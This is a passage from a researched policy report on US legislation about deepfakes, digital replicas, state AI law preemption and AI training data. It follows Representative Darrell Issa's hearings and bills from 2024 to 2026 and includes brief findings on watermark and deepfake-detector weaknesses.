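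The FTC also warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The companies risk penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In its letters, the FTC accused them of having no removal process, which shows a limit of the act. Because the act regulates publishing the images, the agency can only indirectly pursue the companies that sell the tools.

In September, Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that the first sentence in a case under the act was 15 years in prison. The defendant, James Strahler, had used real and AI-generated sexual images and threatened many victims with violence. The act's maximum sentence is two years for publishing an image of an adult and three years for an image of a child, so his other crimes probably account for much of the sentence.

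### The NO FAKES Act

The broader right that the Copyright Office wanted has not become law. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a property right in their voice and visual likeness, which they could license. Its sponsors published a draft in 2023 and introduced versions in 2024, 2025 and May 2026, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026).

The latest version of the bill would require platforms to remove unauthorised replicas on request, with exemptions for parody, news, documentaries and some other uses. Platforms would have to decide whether an exemption applies. Roll Call reports that a platform that makes no good-faith effort to remove fakes could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work. A platform that deletes a lawful parody risks much less. NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues that this would lead platforms to remove too much, although YouTube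 and TikTok support the bill.

The sponsors tried to answer this objection in the 2026 version by letting users contest a removal. A user would have to sign a statement before a notary, give an address and telephone number, and agree to face a lawsuit in federal court. The platform could then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the person who complained had sued. As Manatt notes, the procedure resembles the one for copyright complaints, but copyright law does not require a notary. Many people who make jokes without pay would probably give up. Trendacosta (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of censorship instead of addressing the privacy harms of replicas.

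The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, although Cruz and three other senators raised concerns, mostly about free speech. Cruz then blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

The bill would also ban products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas, but regulating tools carries legal risk. After Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps and xAI's image generator but agrees that the law is far too broad.

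### Adoption and tests of provenance tools

Companies have adopted C2PA fairly widely in tools that create content. OpenAI attaches signed histories to its images and videos, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign the photographs they take. Social media sites have done less. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a signed history to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users the video was not real, in a description they had to open. A California law passed the same year forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping such data, starting in January 2027.

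Watermarks have also done badly against deliberate attacks. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a tool that removes invisible watermarks from images without knowing how the watermark works. After the attack, detectors found the most resistant watermark in at most 43% of images.

In March 2025, the non-profit TrueMedia.org published a test of deepfake detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

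## What Issa said about the report and did afterwards, December 2024 to December 2026

In his one known comment on the task force after it finished its work, Issa said that its chair, Obernolte, was "very inclusive" and encouraged members to learn for themselves instead of pushing his own conclusions on them. The comment appears in Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress*, a profile from 2 January 2025, and is not about copyright, patents or anything else in the report.

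Issa formally accepted the recommendations, since the task force adopted them unanimously, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. But they were general enough for 24 members of both parties to support, so his assent reveals little about what he wanted. His conduct as chairman over the next two years is better evidence of that.

Issa remained chairman of the subcommittee when a new Congress began in January 2025, and "Artificial Intelligence" was added to its name. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet* lists the courts, copyright, patents, trademarks and information technology under its jurisdiction, but has no separate entry for AI. The new name probably helped Issa claim AI bills, but other committees could claim them too. Obernolte sat on two of those committees,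 the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee.

### A trademark bill on digital replicas

On 20 December 2024, three days after the report came out, Issa introduced the Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act (PADRA) with Obernolte and Cline, who had also served on the task force. Issa had already published a discussion draft of the bill by mid-September, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rep. Darrell Issa proposes Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act (PADRA)* (2024).

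The U.S. Congress' *Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act* (2024) would make it easier to prove the public confusion that a trademark claim over a false endorsement requires. If a seller used a digital replica in connection with goods or services, a court would presume confusion unless the seller disproved it. Lainey Wilson, who had told the subcommittee about fake advertisements for weight-loss gummies, would no longer have to prove that viewers might believe them.

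The bill covers only living people and only copies that are almost indistinguishable from the original. It exempts news, satire, teaching and works that are mainly artistic. Websites could not defend themselves with Section 230, the federal law that shields them from most lawsuits over what their users post. PADRA would leave state laws in place, but a plaintiff who chose to use the presumption would give up most other claims over the same use of the replica, including claims under state law.

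PADRA is more definite than the national likeness right that the task force had offered Congress as an option, but it covers much less. It applies only to replicas of living people used in selling something. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI and copyright, preferred this narrow approach to the broad new right in the NO FAKES Act. Rothman's testimony in Los Angeles suggests a weakness, however, because she thought many victims could already win the false endorsement cases that PADRA would make easier.

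The bill's definition of a replica includes a "characteristic of the creative works" of a person, if people would associate it only with that person. That might cover a very distinctive style, although the Copyright Office had advised against protecting style.

PADRA lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended. At a hearing in September 2025, Issa entered its text in the record and said that it had bipartisan support and that he wanted to advance it.

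### State AI laws

That hearing was mainly about preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. The task force had devoted a chapter to preemption, calling the subject complex and recommending only a study of the rules that already apply to AI. One reason for the complexity is that Congress can preempt in several ways. It can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, set a maximum standard, or forbid states to regulate while setting no federal standard itself. Republicans tried the last approach in the summer of 2025 with a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

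Republicans then looked for another way to restrain the states, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025). Issa held his hearing on 18 September 2025, and the House Judiciary Committee published the full transcript as *AI at a Crossroads* (2026). In his opening statement, Issa said that the states had about a thousand pieces of AI legislation between them. He argued that companies facing a "patchwork" of conflicting rules would hold back new technology, and that the United States could then lose its lead over China. He mainly criticized California, which he called the home of innovation and the "new bastion of regulation".

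Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, gave the best argument for federal control. He distinguished the development of AI from its use. A state that regulates AI in its own schools or hospitals mainly affects its own residents. But companies don't train a separate model for each state, so if one large state regulates training, everyone else gets a model built to its rules. Frazier said farmers can build new pig pens for the Californian market, but a second frontier model would cost a billion dollars. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted Congress to start by preempting state rules for the most advanced models.

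Hank Johnson replied that preemption could remove common law, which judges develop case by case, as well as statutes. Much American law on negligence and dangerous products is common law, and families were already using it to sue AI companies. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, was in the room. Johnson pointed out that the Supreme Court has interpreted a federal law's reference to a state's "requirements" to include common-law duties. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the full committee, objected that a moratorium would leave a vacuum, and that Congress had not abolished state child labour laws while it was still considering a national one.

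Issa agreed with much of this. After Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, complained about preempting state laws with nothing to replace them, he told her that preemption "without a solution" would not be "well received". He spent most of his own questioning time on what the states should keep. He said the law had not needed major changes when people began to injure one another with horses and then with cars, and suggested it could treat bots in much the same way. He also told the families that a federal law should not stop their lawsuits.

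Frazier agreed with him that common law survives unless Congress overrides it in very clear language. But Johnson's example shows that an ordinary word such as "requirements" can be clear enough. So any bill of the kind Issa wanted would need an express exception for common law, and he seemed to recognise this.

His position on state statutes is less clear. Unlike a lawsuit, which usually compensates people after an injury, a statute can require a company to test its product first. Issa opened the hearing by warning against a patchwork of such statutes, but when Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told him that states should be free to experiment with their own laws as well as the common law, Issa answered, "I fully agree with you." If he meant both statements, he must have wanted to preserve some state AI laws and preempt others, but he did not say which.

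Lieu asked Richards about compliance if one state required no testing of a new model, another required tests in 27 areas and a third in 35. Richards conceded that it would be "very challenging" and said he would welcome a reasonable federal AI statute. He opposed only broad preemption. By the end of the hearing, Richards and Issa were closer than their opening statements suggested. Issa still went further than the task force, because he wanted Congress to legislate and the task force had wanted it to study the matter first.

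The task force came up twice, when Lieu recalled its bipartisan recommendations and when Lofgren asked Issa to use his influence to have it revived as a special subcommittee of the Science Committee. Issa replied that he agreed on the need to act and looked forward to bipartisan legislation, but he did not respond to her request. His reason may have been jurisdictional, since her plan would have strengthened a rival to his own subcommittee. He placed President Trump's AI Action Plan and a speech by Vice President Vance in the record, but not the task force's report.

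### Training data, licences and inventions

Near the end of the September hearing, Issa asked about "ingestion", meaning taking in works and other data to train AI. He said 50 states and 210 countries could not easily set separate rules for it, and suggested that the federal government lead on intellectual property standards and speak for the country abroad. Thierer agreed. The suggestion would change little domestically because copyright is already almost entirely federal, as Issa noted a few minutes later. It also leaves open, as the task force did, whether training is fair use.

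Other members asked the more pointed questions. Cline asked whether developers should have to make their training data traceable. Frazier would accept only "broad overviews" of the sources and warned that restricting access to data would produce worse AI. He also argued that copyright was a poor way to reward artists, because much of the money from the *Bartz* settlement would go to publishers.

David Bray of the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, proposed federated learning, in which the developer sends a model to wherever the data is, the model trains there, and only the changes to the model go back. A musician could keep her catalogue on her own server and charge for each training run. Artists now have no record that a developer has used their songs, and this method would create one. It would not measure how much the songs had contributed to the model, a problem no one at Issa's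 first hearing in 2023 could solve, and it would do nothing about works that developers have already copied.

In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to leave fair use to the courts and also suggested protecting people against unauthorised use of their voice or likeness, as Giella reports. At a Senate hearing in May, Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, similarly called for a federal law on replicas but thought that legislation on training might be premature, according to Donaldson (2026) in *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was uneasy about waiting. He said the courts had already made patent eligibility narrower than Congress intended, and that something similar could happen to copyright.

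Issa's next major hearing on the subject, on 30 June 2026, fitted this division. The House Judiciary Committee Republicans' notice, *A Midlife Crisis?* (2026), listed piracy, counterfeiting and abusive digital replicas as the hearing's subjects. Members brought up training anyway. According to Rev's transcript, *Actor Sean Astin Testifies in IP Protection Hearing*, Raskin said he had learned from a postcard that Anthropic had used three of his books. He complained that the company could profit from his research and style without paying for them.

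Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, asked why an AI company should have to pay to use a book when he could give a friend a used copy. Bhamati Viswanathan, a copyright scholar at Columbia Law School, answered that the companies had taken the books, and that someone who is given a book still has no right to copy it. She told Johnson that developers should have to disclose the works they use, and she favoured licensing as the remedy. The Copyright Alliance's *Hearing Confirms Congress is Moving Ahead with Legislation to Protect Creators* covers these exchanges in detail but reports no view of Issa's on training, licensing or disclosure.

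Issa's most specific ideas on disclosure and payment are still the searchable index and the industry-wide payment from May 2023, both of which go further than the report. He was in a strong position to turn them into a bill after 2024, but Dean and Moran brought the TRAIN Act to the House.

The two hearings add even less on inventions made with AI. In September 2025 Issa mentioned patents only as a field that needs a single federal standard. In April 2024 he had suggested that applicants disclose their prompts, and Laporte had objected. That suggestion is also more specific than anything in the report.

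### The promise to move the NO FAKES Act

Issa opened the June 2026 hearing by saying that Congress tends either to do nothing or to overreact, and that either would be a mistake. He again asked for one federal standard for AI, and compared it to the 1972 decision to bring recorded music under federal copyright. The comparison also supports his critics, because Congress gave the owners of new recordings a federal right in 1972, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have removed state protections without replacing them.

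He went much further on digital replicas than he had before, and further than the task force had. In 2024 he had not committed to the No AI FRAUD Act, and his own PADRA dealt only with commerce. Now he promised that the broader NO FAKES Act was "going to move under my watch" and said he intended to get it out of committee, according to IPWatchdog's *House IP Subcommittee, Witnesses Urge Action on Site Blocking Mechanism, NO FAKES* (2026). Sean Astin, the actor who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, had just testified that its members had almost no way to protect themselves.

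Christopher Mohr of the Software and Information Industry Association, who had also testified in Los Angeles in 2024, supported a federal right but not this version of it. He said the bill would replace state rules only for expressive works, so companies would still face different state laws for other uses. He also thought it made wrongly removed material too hard to restore. His first objection should have troubled Issa in particular, because Issa had wanted a uniform national standard since the Los Angeles hearing.

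Issa may have expected to change the text, since the Copyright Alliance reports him as saying that the two sides were close to a final compromise. *Issa commits to US Judiciary votes on deepfake, anti-piracy legislation* (Robertson, 2026) reports that he wanted the bill to pass the full Judiciary Committee before the end of the term. He could not ensure that alone, because Jim Jordan of Ohio chaired the committee and controlled its agenda. There was also a precedent for delay. In September 2025 Issa had described his hearing as "perhaps the last" on AI before several bills went to a committee vote, and nine months later he expected the June hearing to be the last before the replica and piracy bills advanced.

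Issa does not seem to have given up on the trademark approach. On 3 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10025 (119th)* (2026), the House received a Republican bill with the same official title as PADRA and sent it to the Judiciary Committee. It is probably a new version of his bill. Trademark law could cover fake endorsements while the NO FAKES Act covered most other replicas, but PADRA would also be a fallback if the larger bill failed. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

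In September Issa introduced another bill, which targets foreign websites that distribute stolen films and other works, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Darrell Issa Introduces Bill Designed To Combat Online Piracy* (2026). The bill is part of his long-standing work on copyright and is not about AI.

### The end of his chairmanship

Issa was already planning to retire by the June hearing. In November 2025 California voters had approved a new map of House districts that favoured Democrats and drastically changed his own. He first insisted that he was not quitting, but then decided to retire rather than fight a difficult campaign, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Darrell Issa of California says he will retire*. He announced this on 6 March 2026 and promised to keep working for the rest of the year, Ballotpedia News' *Rep. Darrell Issa becomes the 55th U.S. House member* (2026)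 reports.

Marni von Wilpert, a Democrat on the San Diego City Council, defeated the Republican Jim Desmond for the seat in November, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Marni von Wilpert wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Republicans also lost their House majority, so a Democrat would have taken over the subcommittee in January 2027 even if Issa had stayed. Somebody else will have to reintroduce any of his bills that have not passed by then.
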